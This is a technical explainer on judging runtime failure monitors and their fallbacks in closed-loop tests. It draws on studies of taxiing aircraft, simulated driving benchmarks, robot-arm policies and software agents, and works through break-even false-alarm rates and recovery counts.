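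- Monitor: the monitor runs at its frozen threshold, and its alarms trigger the fallback.
- Perfect alarms: the software triggers the fallback in the first frame of every hazardous failure and at no other time. The runs without a monitor show which failures lead to harm and when they start.
- Random alarms: the fallback starts as often as in the monitor arm, but at unrelated times. An easy way to do this is to play back the alarms from one drive during another, which preserves their number and length.
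- Fallback always on: the fallback takes over at the start of every drive.

Suppose testers simulate 1,000 one-minute drives with the example vehicle, and 100 of them contain a hazardous failure. The monitor raises 90 true alarms and about 100 false ones, at a rate of 6 false alarms an hour. Each alarm makes the vehicle stop for ten seconds, and in 3% of the stops another car hits it. In the last arm, the vehicle starts at 30 mph, brakes immediately and stays stopped.

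| Arm | Stops | Collisions due to perception | Collisions due to stopping | All collisions | Driving time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Monitor | 190 | 31 | 6 | 37 | 3% |
| Perfect alarms | 100 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2% |
| Random alarms | 190 | 95 | 6 | 101 | 3% |
| Fallback always on | 1,000 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 96% |

The monitor and its fallback prevent a net 63 collisions. Random stops prevent none, so the benefit comes from the timing of the alarms. If random stops had cut the collisions to 50, most of the benefit would have come from stopping the drive, regardless of when. The simulated braking test by Chahine and colleagues did not rule out that possibility. Better alarms could prevent up to 24 more collisions, reducing the total from 37 to 13. Preventing the last 13 would take a better fallback or better perception.

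The always-on arm measures how dangerous the fallback is when nothing is wrong. The evaluator also has to report progress, because the vehicle in this arm hardly moves yet has fewer collisions here than the monitored one. Failures are far more common in these drives than on the road, so collisions caused by perception failures need a separate column from those caused by stopping. The evaluator can then weight each by how often failures and false alarms occur in real use.

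Because all the arms use the same drives, the evaluator can also compare them drive by drive. Only the unmonitored vehicle collides in 69 drives, both collide in 31, and only the monitored vehicle collides in six. The net reduction is 63 drives with a collision, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46 to 80. The six drives are worth examining closely because the monitor may have caused those collisions.

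It may also have had nothing to do with them, because identical seeds do not guarantee identical drives. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that runs in the CARLA driving simulator vary significantly even with the same initial conditions and events, mainly because of collisions and heavy computer load. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists other causes, such as rounding in the physics calculations and small variations in a neural network's response time. A simple check is to run the arm without a monitor twice. If five drives that ended safely the first time end in a collision the second time, chance could explain most of the six. Running every drive several times in each arm and comparing collision rates solves this problem.

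None of the published tests described below has all five arms, so each leaves part of the result unexplained.

### A sensitive detector with a weak fallback

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) extends the aircraft-taxiing study by Gupta and colleagues. That study took its labels from the set of starting states from which the aircraft ends up off the runway. The same set can also measure closed-loop safety. Computing it with and without the monitor and its fallback shows how many starting states they make safe, and the result does not depend on which scenarios the testers picked.

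The extended study replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates the set from about a million samples and takes time of day and cloud cover as inputs. The computation took about 15 hours, while Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that simulating a million taxi runs one by one would take about 70 days.

The monitor is an image classifier. Each time it flags an image, the fallback slows the aircraft by 0.01 m/s, and normal control resumes at the first image the classifier labels safe. With this fallback, the share of starting states from which the aircraft ended up off the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, a relative reduction of 42%.

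On images from a time of day that was not in the training data, the classifier's recall averaged 98.0% with the default threshold and 99.2% with a stricter one, both much higher than 42%. Anyone who judged the system by recall would have expected it to prevent nearly all the failures.

The gap probably exists mainly because the fallback is so gentle. The system processes 25 images a second, so even an unbroken series of alarms slows the aircraft by only 0.25 m/s². From its normal 5 m/s, it would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop, while the computed failures all happen within ten seconds. Slowing down still helps because the controller sets the turn rate, so a slower aircraft turns in a tighter curve. The fallback also ends too easily, since a single missed image in a series of alarms returns the aircraft to normal control. A rule that holds the fallback for a few seconds would prevent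 this.

The fallback also can't save some starting states. An aircraft that starts close to the runway's edge can't turn back in time, even with a correct view of the runway. A few states may have failed before the run begins. The grid in Gupta and colleagues' study extends 11 metres to each side of the centreline, but the limit is 10 metres, so about 9% of its positions are already outside. If the published percentages cover the same range, the fallback saved about two thirds of the failing states that started within the limit.

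Recall still matters. In the earlier study, Gupta and colleagues used the same fallback with a classifier whose recall averaged about 94%, and the failing share fell from 25.75% to only 18.24%, a 29% reduction. Five more points of recall seem to have had a large effect. One likely reason is that the classifier's mistakes cluster at the edge of the failing set, where a slight slowdown may be enough to save the aircraft.

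But the newer classifier also raises more false alarms. At San Francisco airport, the stricter threshold gave a recall of 99.9% but classified only about 71% of all images correctly, so nearly all of its mistakes were alarms on safe images. Part of the improvement may therefore come from taxiing more slowly everywhere. A test arm in which the aircraft always taxis slowly, with no classifier, would show whether it does.

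A fallback that slows the vehicle can also look better than it is when the test has a fixed time limit. In a ten-second test, an aircraft that would have left the runway after nine seconds may slow down and leave it after twelve, so the test misses the failure. The evaluator should continue each run until the vehicle has stopped or is clearly safe.

Other recent tests also found that the fallback was a weak point. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyzed 30 failed simulated missions. The monitor had activated the fallback in all 30, but the fallback was not good enough, so better detection alone would not have rescued them. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports both detection and recovery for a real robot that packs reels. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures (83%), and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15, or 72% of all failures. The robot completed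 35 of 40 trials, 22 without a failure and 13 after recovering from one. There were no false alarms, but 40 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% of trials.

A fallback can also run out of time. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) measures how often a walking robot falls and how often its monitor triggers under pushes of several strengths. Under the hardest pushes, the time between a confident alarm and the torso hitting the ground averaged 0.58 seconds. Any fallback meant to soften the fall has to work within that time.

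### Keep the fallback possible at every step

In the setups described so far, the vehicle drives normally until the alarm and only then looks for a safe fallback, which may no longer exist. A delivery drone that loses its vision above a busy road cannot land safely, however early the alarm comes. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by changing how the vehicle behaves before the alarm.

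Sinha and colleagues build on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their controller makes two plans each time. The normal plan is for carrying out the task. The fallback plan leads to a recovery set, a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without its perception system, such as standing still on the ground away from the road. The fallback plan has to work for any wind and perception error within set limits.

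Both plans must begin with the same action. After taking it, the vehicle can continue with either plan, so if an alarm comes at the next step, it already has a safe fallback. If the controller cannot find a normal plan that keeps a fallback available, the vehicle has to wait or take another route. In simulation, the drone slowed down before the road, kept the option of landing on the near side, and crossed only once it had a plan that reached the far side. A comparison drone, which looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, crash-landed on the road.

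The fallback plan is safe only if the alarm comes no later than the first perception fault, which Sinha and colleagues define as an error outside the set limits. They therefore choose the alarm threshold from complete runs. In each calibration run, they record the monitor's score at the first fault, which gives one independent score per run.

Suppose 99 calibration runs contain a fault, and engineers accept a 10% chance of missing the next one. They set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of the 99 scores. If the next fault comes from the same kind of run, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 10% chance of falling below the threshold and being missed. This is a form of conformal calibration, and its guarantee doesn't require the scores to follow a particular distribution.

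Let $\delta$ be the accepted risk and $n$ the number of calibration runs with a fault. The guarantee for the complete system is

$$\Pr(\text{no safety violation during the run}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{1}{n+1} - \text{TV}$$

TV is the total variation distance between calibration and use. It is the largest difference between an event's probability in calibration and its probability in use, where events are defined by the vehicle's state, its perception output and the monitor's score at the first fault. TV is 0 if calibration matches use exactly.

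The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The controller has a correct model of how the vehicle moves, and disturbances such as wind stay within known limits.
- The measurements that the fallback uses, such as speed, are always accurate.
- A recovery set exists, and the vehicle has a safe fallback when the run begins.
- The calibration runs are independent of each other.

The guarantee holds even if the monitor's score is useless, but the vehicle will then stop all the time.

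Changing the controller can break the guarantee even if the monitor and the weather stay the same. Suppose engineers calibrate with a controller that keeps an aircraft within a metre of the centreline, then install one that lets it drift three metres away. The camera then views the runway from new angles, perception fails in different places, and the scores at the first fault change. If TV rises to 0.2, a guarantee of 90% drops to 70%. In practice nobody knows TV, and Sinha and colleagues point out that they cannot bound it tightly without further assumptions.

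They solve this by collecting the calibration runs with the same fallback-safe controller and triggering the fallback from the simulator's true data at the first fault. Until then, the vehicle behaves exactly as it will in use, so TV is 0 as long as the mix of environments stays the same. An evaluator who changes the planner, the speed or the fallback has to collect new runs.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on a simulated taxiing aircraft. They trained its vision network only on clear mornings, then made the weather worse during the runs. The fallback braked the aircraft to a stop. They calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900, with a guaranteed risk of at most 10%, and the aircraft never left its permitted part of the runway. When they simulated the stopped runs again without the fallback, the aircraft failed in more than 80% of them, so at most one stop in five was unnecessary. That is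 a good result for such a simple monitor.

Guaranteeing a risk of at most 10% takes at least ten calibration runs with faults, but guaranteeing 1 in 10,000 takes at least 10,000 runs, which few developers have. The method also doesn't allow the vehicle to return to normal control after an alarm, so if a car drives on after false alarms, its developers would need a new safety argument for the rest of the journey.

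Chakraborty and colleagues also used conformal calibration for their taxiing monitor, but on single images, with a target recall of 99.5%. At Newark, an airport missing from the calibration data, recall under clear skies was 98.1%. They warned that the guarantee does not cover new runways. Even 99.5% recall on single images would not guarantee that 99.5% of taxi runs end safely.

### AutoAgent0 and the cost of stopping

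For cars, the most detailed recent comparison uses *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something unusual, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a wall with a picture of a road on it. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's true data succeeded on more than 95% of the unusual routes, so nearly all of them are solvable. On average, the seven driving models tested had success rates 22.8% lower on the unusual routes.

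*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a monitor and a fallback to existing driving networks without retraining them. It works in four steps:

1. A separate detector uses cameras, lidar and radar to make its own list of objects, and further checks remove false detections and add missed ones.
2. A set of fixed rules scores each path that the driving network proposes, mainly for collisions, leaving the road and progress. Paths that score too low are rejected.
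3. If no path passes, a vision-language model looks at the camera images and chooses from 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or driving around an obstacle. Software turns the choice into exact paths, which must pass the same rules.
4. If no manoeuvre passes after a limited number of attempts, the car brakes.

The system therefore monitors plans as well as perception. The main comparison with other monitors used 160 Fail2Drive routes and the driving network SparseDriveV2. A route counted as a success if the car finished it without a collision, a serious traffic violation or a timeout.

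| System | Successful routes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 102 of 160 | 63.8% |
| With braking when other road users are too close | 89 of 160 | 55.6% |
| With braking when the network is uncertain | 74 of 160 | 46.3% |
| With AutoAgent0 | 134 of 160 | 83.8% |

AutoAgent0 raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 29. Each route had only one run, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The car succeeded less often with either braking monitor than with no monitor. The braking monitors did not necessarily cause more crashes, because a car that stops behind an obstacle and never moves again also fails the route.

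A second experiment, on all 200 routes, separates harm from progress by adding the parts of AutoAgent0 one at a time.

| System | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Rules added, braking as the only fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Object list corrected as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Recovery manoeuvres added (complete system) | 83.4% | 0.145 |
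| Complete system with the simulator's true object list | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rules alone prevented almost 80% of the collisions but slightly lowered the success rate. Adding the recovery manoeuvres got many more cars to their destination but nearly tripled collisions, from 0.050 to 0.145 per route. An operator who cares most about injuries might prefer the version that only brakes, even though fewer cars reach their destination with it.

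The last row is close to the perfect-alarm arm, because the rules work with true information about the surroundings. Better perception for the monitor would raise success by about seven points but remove only about a quarter of the remaining collisions. The rest come from the rules, the manoeuvres or the driving network.

Another arm chose the recovery manoeuvre at random. It succeeded on 73.0% of the routes with 0.210 collisions per route, compared with 74.0% and 0.050 for braking alone, so extra manoeuvres help only if the system chooses well among them. This arm randomised the response to an alarm but not the timing of the alarm, so the random-alarm arm described above would be a useful addition.

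The threshold for the rules shows the same conflict between safety and progress. On 34 routes, the lowest threshold led to six collisions and four timeouts, while the highest led to no collisions and 12 timeouts. The chosen value, 0.43, led to two of each. But the neighbouring values, 0.40 and 0.45, led to four and five collisions, which suggests that 0.43 did better partly by chance.

Two features of the test make AutoAgent0 look better than it would on the road. The simulator paused while the language model chose a manoeuvre, which took a median of about 4.2 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels 56 metres in that time, and *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that the results do not show that the system would protect the car during such a delay. The added detector also has sensors that the driving network lacks, and part of its training used images and labels from CARLA. Some of the gain over the network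 alone therefore comes from better sensing. The braking monitors used the same detector, so the comparison with them is fairer.

The gain also depends on the driving network. AutoAgent0 raised the success rate from 32.0% to 69.0% with UniAD, a weaker network, and from 85.0% to 90.3% with BridgeDrive, a stronger one. A monitor's closed-loop result applies to the system in which it was tested, and an evaluator should expect a smaller gain if the perception or planning software improves.

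### Check the simulator against the road

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that Fail2Drive results transfer directly to real driving. A simulator's images, traffic and faults can each mislead an evaluator, so each needs a separate check.

Rendered images differ from real ones in texture, lighting and sensor noise, which can change a monitor's scores even when perception works equally well on both. Switching simulators can also change the scores. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) tested detectors of unusual robot movements, with a threshold set for 1% false positives in one simulator. In a second simulator, the false positive rate stayed at 1% on flat ground but rose to as much as 7% on rough ground. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, found that detection results from a simulated industrial process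 did not carry over to a real plant, although both tests constructed the disturbances the same way.

To check the simulated images, the evaluator can recreate some recorded drives in the simulator and run the monitor on both versions with the same threshold. If its false-positive rate is 0.1% on the rendered frames and 0.7% on the real ones, the example vehicle would have about 42 false alarms an hour instead of 6, assuming bursts of the same length. Recall needs a separate comparison on recorded real failures. The evaluator should also repeat part of the test on hardware, as *RAPT* (2026) did for its humanoid-robot monitor after simulation.

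Simulated traffic matters most when measuring the danger of the fallback. Suppose a car follows the example vehicle at 15 m/s with a gap of 15 metres, and both can brake equally hard. When the vehicle stops suddenly, the gap shrinks by 15 metres for every second the following driver takes to react. A simulated driver who reacts in half a second stops with 7.5 metres to spare, one who takes a second and a half hits the vehicle, and one who follows a recorded path without reacting almost certainly does too. The simulator's settings alone can therefore determine whether a false alarm looks harmless or dangerous.

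The evaluator should run the arms with the other drivers set to attentive, slow and unresponsive, and report all three results. If the monitor reduces harm only when those drivers react within half a second, the case for it is weak. Recordings of real hard braking can show how quickly following drivers respond, and so which setting is most realistic.

Injected faults may be easier to detect than natural ones. Almost any monitor can detect a black camera image, while a natural failure may be a single missed cyclist in an otherwise normal scene. The choice of faults also affects how much harm they do. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) injected sensor faults into the driver-assistance software openpilot. Faults chosen through a systematic hazard analysis covered more hazards than random faults did.

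The injected fault also has to enter the software before the point where the monitor takes its data, and it should leave no traces that a natural failure would not. If testers delete a cyclist from the detector's finished list, the detector's internal values still look normal, so a monitor that reads those values, as TRIM does, could not detect the fault. If they instead cover the cyclist with a grey patch, the patch itself may set off the alarm.

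Evaluators can check the injected failures by comparing their type, duration and distance with those of natural failures from recorded drives, then measuring the monitor's recall on both sets. If the monitor detects 98% of the injected failures but only 70% of the natural ones, the closed-loop test overstates the safety gain, and the evaluators should inject copies of the natural failures instead.

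Some of the injected faults should affect the fallback too. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that one fault in a shared sensor can disable several safeguards at once, and recommends testing the safeguards separately and together. If the example vehicle's fallback uses the same camera to find a place to pull over, the test should include drives in which that camera fails after the alarm.

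## Decide whether acting on the alarms is worth it

A vehicle should act on its monitor's alarms if the harm avoided on true alarms exceeds the harm and delay caused by false ones. Let $\lambda$ be the number of hazardous failures per hour, $s$ the share of them that the alarm and the fallback prevent, $H$ the harm of one such failure, and $c$ the average cost of a false alarm in the same units. With $F$ false alarms per hour, acting is worthwhile if

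$$\lambda s H > F c$$

The two sides are equal at the break-even false-alarm rate:

$$F^* = \frac{\lambda s H}{c}$$

The example vehicle has 0.001 hazardous failures an hour. If all of its timely alarms prevent the harm, $s$ is 0.75, and the vehicle makes 8,000 needless stops for every failure it prevents. At ten seconds each, these stops add up to 22 hours of delay, which many people would accept to prevent a serious collision. The danger of stopping matters more, so the table leaves out the delay and treats $c/H$ as the chance that a needless stop causes equally serious harm.

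| Chance of equally serious harm per needless stop | Break-even false-alarm rate | Should the vehicle act, at 6 false alarms an hour? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 1 every 40 hours | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.75 an hour | No |
| 1 in 8,000 | 6 an hour | Makes no difference |
| 1 in 100,000 | 75 an hour | Yes |

The first row uses the collision rate from the five-arm simulation, where the monitor looked worthwhile because one drive in ten contained a hazardous failure. On the road, the same stops would do far more harm than good unless the rear-end collisions were very mild.

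### What each response can still rescue

The share of failures prevented depends on the response as well as the alarm. *RESCUE* measures this for simulated robot arms. The arms carry out tabletop tasks under the control of two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which follow written instructions. The method has three steps:

1. Run the task normally and save the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten time steps.
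2. Restore a saved state and try a response. Either the policy simply continues, or the arm first runs a fixed recovery script: it freezes, lets go of anything it is gripping, backs away and hands control back to the policy.
3. Repeat each response four times with small random disturbances to the arm's movements, or 16 times if the result is close, and count the successes.

The experiment covered 1,562 episodes, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 branches, which are restarts from saved states. The comparison is of little use unless restoring a state reproduces the original situation exactly. In a check of 3,000 replays, all matched the recorded motion.

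Let $Q(s_t,a)$ be the probability that response $a$, started from the state at step $t$, completes the task in the time left. The recoverability horizon is the latest saved step at which the best available response reaches a chosen probability $\tau$:

$$\text{horizon} = \max\{t : \max_{a} Q(s_t,a) \ge \tau\}$$

The main results use $\tau = 0.5$. Because four branches are few, $Q$ is deliberately estimated low, using the lower quartile of a Bayesian estimate, so two successes in four are not enough. The horizon resembles the action deadline for a braking car, but it comes from trial runs instead of a braking formula. Some failures have no horizon because no saved state meets the criterion.

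The next table counts the failures that had at least one recoverable state.

| Policy and test conditions | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by moderate noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by strong noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable with both responses available, compared with 14 when continuing was the only option. The median horizon moved from step 44 to step 64 of a 220-step episode. This gain does not come from the random disturbances. Without them, the script could still recover 31 of the 61 failures that could be replayed exactly, while continuing recovered none.

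The script made things worse in the last two rows. The weakened policies usually failed because of noise in their movements, and a second try with less noise often worked, so the script mostly used up time. A fallback that helps one robot can hurt another, and a failure that seems impossible to fix with one fallback may be easy to fix with a different one.

An alarm before the horizon doesn't guarantee recovery either. In eight of the 20 failures that the researchers examined more closely, the script's chance of success dropped and rose again rather than falling steadily. An evaluator should therefore check the state at the moment of the alarm, as well as whether the alarm came before the horizon.

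### The break-even rate for stopping and starting again

An alternative to recovery after an alarm is to stop, reset the scene and start a new attempt. *RESCUE* assigns a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a successful episode of median length. A failed attempt runs until the time limit and then needs a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining time. A false alarm ends an attempt that would have succeeded.

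The break-even false-alarm rate, here the share of successful episodes interrupted by an alarm, is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c_t\,(T_f-t_d)}{\Delta + C_{\text{never}}}, \qquad \Delta = 1 + c_t\,(t_{\text{fa}} - T_s)$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $d$ the share of failures with an alarm, and $c_t$ the cost of one time step. Failures last $T_f$ steps, and the alarm comes at step $t_d$ on average. False alarms come at step $t_{\text{fa}}$, in episodes that would have succeeded after $T_s$ steps. $C_{\text{never}}$ is the expected cost of completing a task without ever intervening.

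The published example uses OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, with a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for some time.

1. The policy fails in 13.72% of attempts, so there are $0.1372/0.8628 = 0.159$ failures per success.
2. A successful episode has a median length of 97 steps, so one step costs $0.1/97 = 0.00103$. A true alarm at step 133 saves 87 of the 220 steps, worth 0.0897. The monitor flags 87.9% of failures, so it saves 0.0788 per failure.
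3. A false alarm at step 61.9 costs one reset but saves the 54.1 steps that the attempt still needed, so $\Delta$ is 0.944. Completing the task from a new start costs another 0.297, for a total of 1.241.
4. The break-even rate is $0.159 \times 0.0788 / 1.241$, or 1.01%.

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. Per attempt, it saved about 0.011 resets on failures and added 0.078 on false alarms. Each completed task took 0.0835 more resets than with no monitor (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139), an increase of 28%. For π0.5, the break-even rate was only 0.45%, and the actual rate was 7.04%.

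A better detector would not help much. Even if it recognised every failure at the first step, it would save less than a quarter of a reset each time, so acting on its alarms would be worthwhile only if false alarms occurred in no more than about 3% of OpenVLA-OFT's successful episodes. The threshold was set using a target of 5%, so this operating point could have been ruled out before the test.

The researchers also chose thresholds by minimising cost on separate data. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the threshold chosen this way raised no alarms on the test data. Responding with the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but even then no monitor was demonstrably better than having none on the altered tasks.

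### Monitors that pass on detection and fail on cost

The usual evaluation scores would have led to the opposite decision. *RESCUE* compares five monitors, each under up to four test conditions, for 15 combinations in all. A monitor passes if its entire 95% confidence interval is better than the reference value, such as 0.5 for AUROC.

| Criterion | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|
| AUROC over the whole episode | 15 of 15 |
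| AUROC over an early window set for each task | 9 of 15 |
| AUROC before step 100 | 11 of 15 |
| AUCPDT, the score that combines precision and detection time | 15 of 15 |
| Alarms before the recoverability horizon | 11 of 15 |
| Lower cost than random alarms | 5 of 15 |
| Lower cost than never intervening | 0 of 15 |

The monitors passed the five detection and timing criteria in 61 of 75 verdicts, but passed the comparison with never intervening in none of 15. The 75 verdicts are not independent, because they share data and several criteria are closely related. A combination can also fail the comparison with never intervening because there are too few data to show a small benefit. It is possible to pass this comparison, since a monitor deliberately given access to the true outcome did so under all four conditions.

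Beating random alarms turned out to be a weak test. When the researchers reversed the simple movement monitor's scores, it still beat random alarms under all four conditions. Deciding whether to install a monitor therefore requires comparing it with having no monitor.

### How episode length can produce a perfect AUROC

Part of the disagreement comes from episode length. All 262 failures in *RESCUE* ran to the 220-step limit, while successful episodes ended as soon as the arm completed its task. A score that only counts steps therefore separates failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 on all 18 validation sets and on three further sets of unseen tasks. It is useless as a warning because at step 50 a failing episode and a successful one have the same count.

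Less obvious scores benefit too. Researchers often score each episode by the monitor's highest score during it, and a longer episode has more chances to produce a high one. If a monitor outputs an independent random number at every step, the highest of 220 numbers exceeds the highest of 97 with probability $220/(220+97)$, so pure noise has an AUROC of 0.69.

Comparing episodes over the same early period corrects this, and it lowered the movement monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637. Another easy check is to compare the monitor with a rule that uses only elapsed time. On OpenVLA-OFT's altered tasks, stopping every unfinished episode at step 168 was worse than never intervening by only 0.004 resets, compared with 0.0835 for the movement monitor. Driving simulations need the same check if failed routes end in a timeout and successful ones end on arrival.

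A similar problem arises with software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) warns that a high AUROC for predicting failures of coding agents can reflect task difficulty or run length. It recommends also calculating AUROC within each task, so that recognising hard tasks doesn't raise a monitor's score.

### When failures are common or do damage

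The negative result in *RESCUE* applies to two fairly reliable policies in a simulator, with assumed costs. Every failure in the experiment is a timeout, with no crashes, broken objects or injuries. A monitor whose alarms can only save time is of little use if a reset costs ten times as much as a successful episode.

Acting on the movement monitor's alarms was still not worthwhile when the time for a successful episode was valued at anything from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. But software can be much easier to reset. If a reset required nothing beyond repeating steps, the same formula would give this monitor a break-even false-alarm rate of about 15%, twice its actual rate. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites FailFast–RestartSmart, a software-agent system that restarts unpromising runs. The system reduced the amount of text the model processed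 and produced by 14.6% to 20.4% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

More frequent failures also help, but only to a limited extent. If half of OpenVLA-OFT's attempts failed and everything else stayed the same, the movement monitor's break-even rate would rise from 1.0% to 3.5%. It could never exceed 6.4%, however common failures became, because successes would become rarer and each one thrown away would take more attempts to replace. A monitor that raises its alarms earlier can do better. In three of six evaluations with the weakened policies, one such monitor, which reads the policy's internal values, required fewer resets per completed task than never intervening. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a test where 34% of attempts failed.

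Severity has a much larger effect. Suppose every failure also damages something, and a timely alarm prevents the damage. The damage avoided goes into the numerator of the formula, and the expected damage without a monitor goes into $C_{\text{never}}$. With the other published inputs unchanged, the movement monitor would have these break-even rates:

| Damage per failure, in resets | If every true alarm is in time | If half of them are |
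|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 35% | 18% |

At its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%, the monitor would be worthwhile once a failure did damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets, or 1.3 if only half the alarms came in time. Dropping a glass could easily do more damage than that, so the finding that no monitor was worthwhile should not be applied to dangerous failures.

### Count recoveries and disruptions

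When it is hard to put a value on each outcome, evaluators can count how many failures an intervention turns into successes and how many successes it turns into failures. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents. Its monitor, a small language model, reads the steps an agent has taken and predicts whether the agent will fail. After an alarm, the software either undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again, or adds a warning to the text the agent reads.

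Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and $q$ the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,q$$

so intervening helps only if

$$p > \frac{q}{r+q}$$

The monitor had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks, but acting on its alarms lowered one agent's success rate on a set of research questions from 64% to 38%. Another agent fell from 57% to 51% on the same kind of task at the default threshold, and no other threshold brought it back to 57%. Random interventions at the same rate gave a success rate of 49%, so most of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all. Vasudev and colleagues traced nearly all of the harm to alarms in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to give the right answer. They recommend blocking these early interventions.

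The outcome was better on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks in which the agents usually fail. In a 50-task pilot, one agent failed 89% of the time. The intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes, which gives a threshold of $0.56/(0.12+0.56)$, or 82%. The agent's failure rate was above this threshold, so the rule predicted a benefit. In the full test, the best intervention raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

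A pilot of this size can reveal that acting on the alarms would do serious harm, but it is too small to settle the decision when the benefit and harm are close. The published percentages are consistent with 16 successes over three runs of each task, with nine of those successes ruined. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for $q$ runs from about 30% to 80%, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 71% and 87% even if $r$ were known exactly.

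Chance may also account for some of the ruined successes. Suppose an agent succeeds at random in 11% of its runs. Repeating the runs without any intervention would "ruin" 89% of the original successes and "rescue" 11% of the original failures. The rule would still correctly predict no net change, because the threshold equals the failure rate, but neither percentage measures what the intervention does. Running the unmonitored system twice, as in a closed-loop test, shows how large the effect of chance is. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* advises judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and giving every action compared the same number of attempts.

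### A stronger policy as the fallback

A less accurate monitor can do more good if the fallback is better and failures are common. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested a monitor for a small, 450-million-parameter robot-arm policy. The monitor's AUROC in the first 30% of an episode was 0.764, well below the software-agent monitor's 0.94. After an alarm, a separate policy about nine times as large takes over for at least 30 steps.

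Chen ran the same 700 simulated episodes with several responses. The small policy alone failed in 646 of them, or 92%.

| Response | Failures rescued | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small policy alone | 0% | 7.7% |
| Large policy takes over after alarms | 10.1% | 15.6% |
| Large policy takes over equally often, without using the alarms | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| Large policy takes over at random steps | 5.1% | 11.0% |
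| Return to an earlier state and let the small policy try again | 15.5% | 20.5% |
| Large policy throughout | 31.9% | 36.0% |

Acting on the alarms doubled the success rate and rescued about twice as many failures as the two controls, so the alarms' timing was useful. The size of that advantage is less certain, because repeating a run in the simulator can change its outcome. When Chen repeatedly replaced some outcomes with ones from alternative runs, the alarms always stayed ahead, but their typical lead over the control in the third row shrank from 5.4 to 2.5 percentage points.

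The takeover turned 65 of the 646 failures into successes and 10 of the 54 successes into failures. With these shares, Vasudev and colleagues' rule implies that the takeover raises the success rate only if the policy fails more than 65% of the time, and the small policy failed 92% of the time. If a better policy failed only 30% of the time and the two shares stayed the same, the takeover would lower its success rate by 10 percentage points.

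Having no monitor can be the wrong baseline, as the last two rows of the table show. An operator who wants the most completed tasks should run the large policy throughout. The alarms make sense if that takes too much computing time, since with them the large policy was active for only 38% of the steps. Chen estimates that this saves 56% of the computation, but bases the estimate on the sizes of the two policies rather than on measured running times. Returning to an earlier state also did better than the takeover, although a real robot may be unable to undo a spill or a dropped block.

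### Harm from fallbacks on the road

Road records give some idea of the harm a needless stop can cause. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), from the regulator's defects office, closes an investigation into hard braking by Cruise's driverless cars. It covers 7,632 hard-braking events and finds that Cruise cars contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a cyclist, pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. That is about one injury crash per 1,900 events.

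If each of the example vehicle's needless stops carried this risk, and the injuries were as serious as those the stops prevent, the break-even rate would be 1.4 false alarms an hour. The vehicle has 6 an hour, so ignoring the alarms would be safer. This estimate is very rough because the count included every event above certain limits, such as a rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. If only a tenth of the events were needless but all the injury crashes followed needless braking, the risk per needless stop would be ten times higher. A gentler fallback would probably carry less risk.

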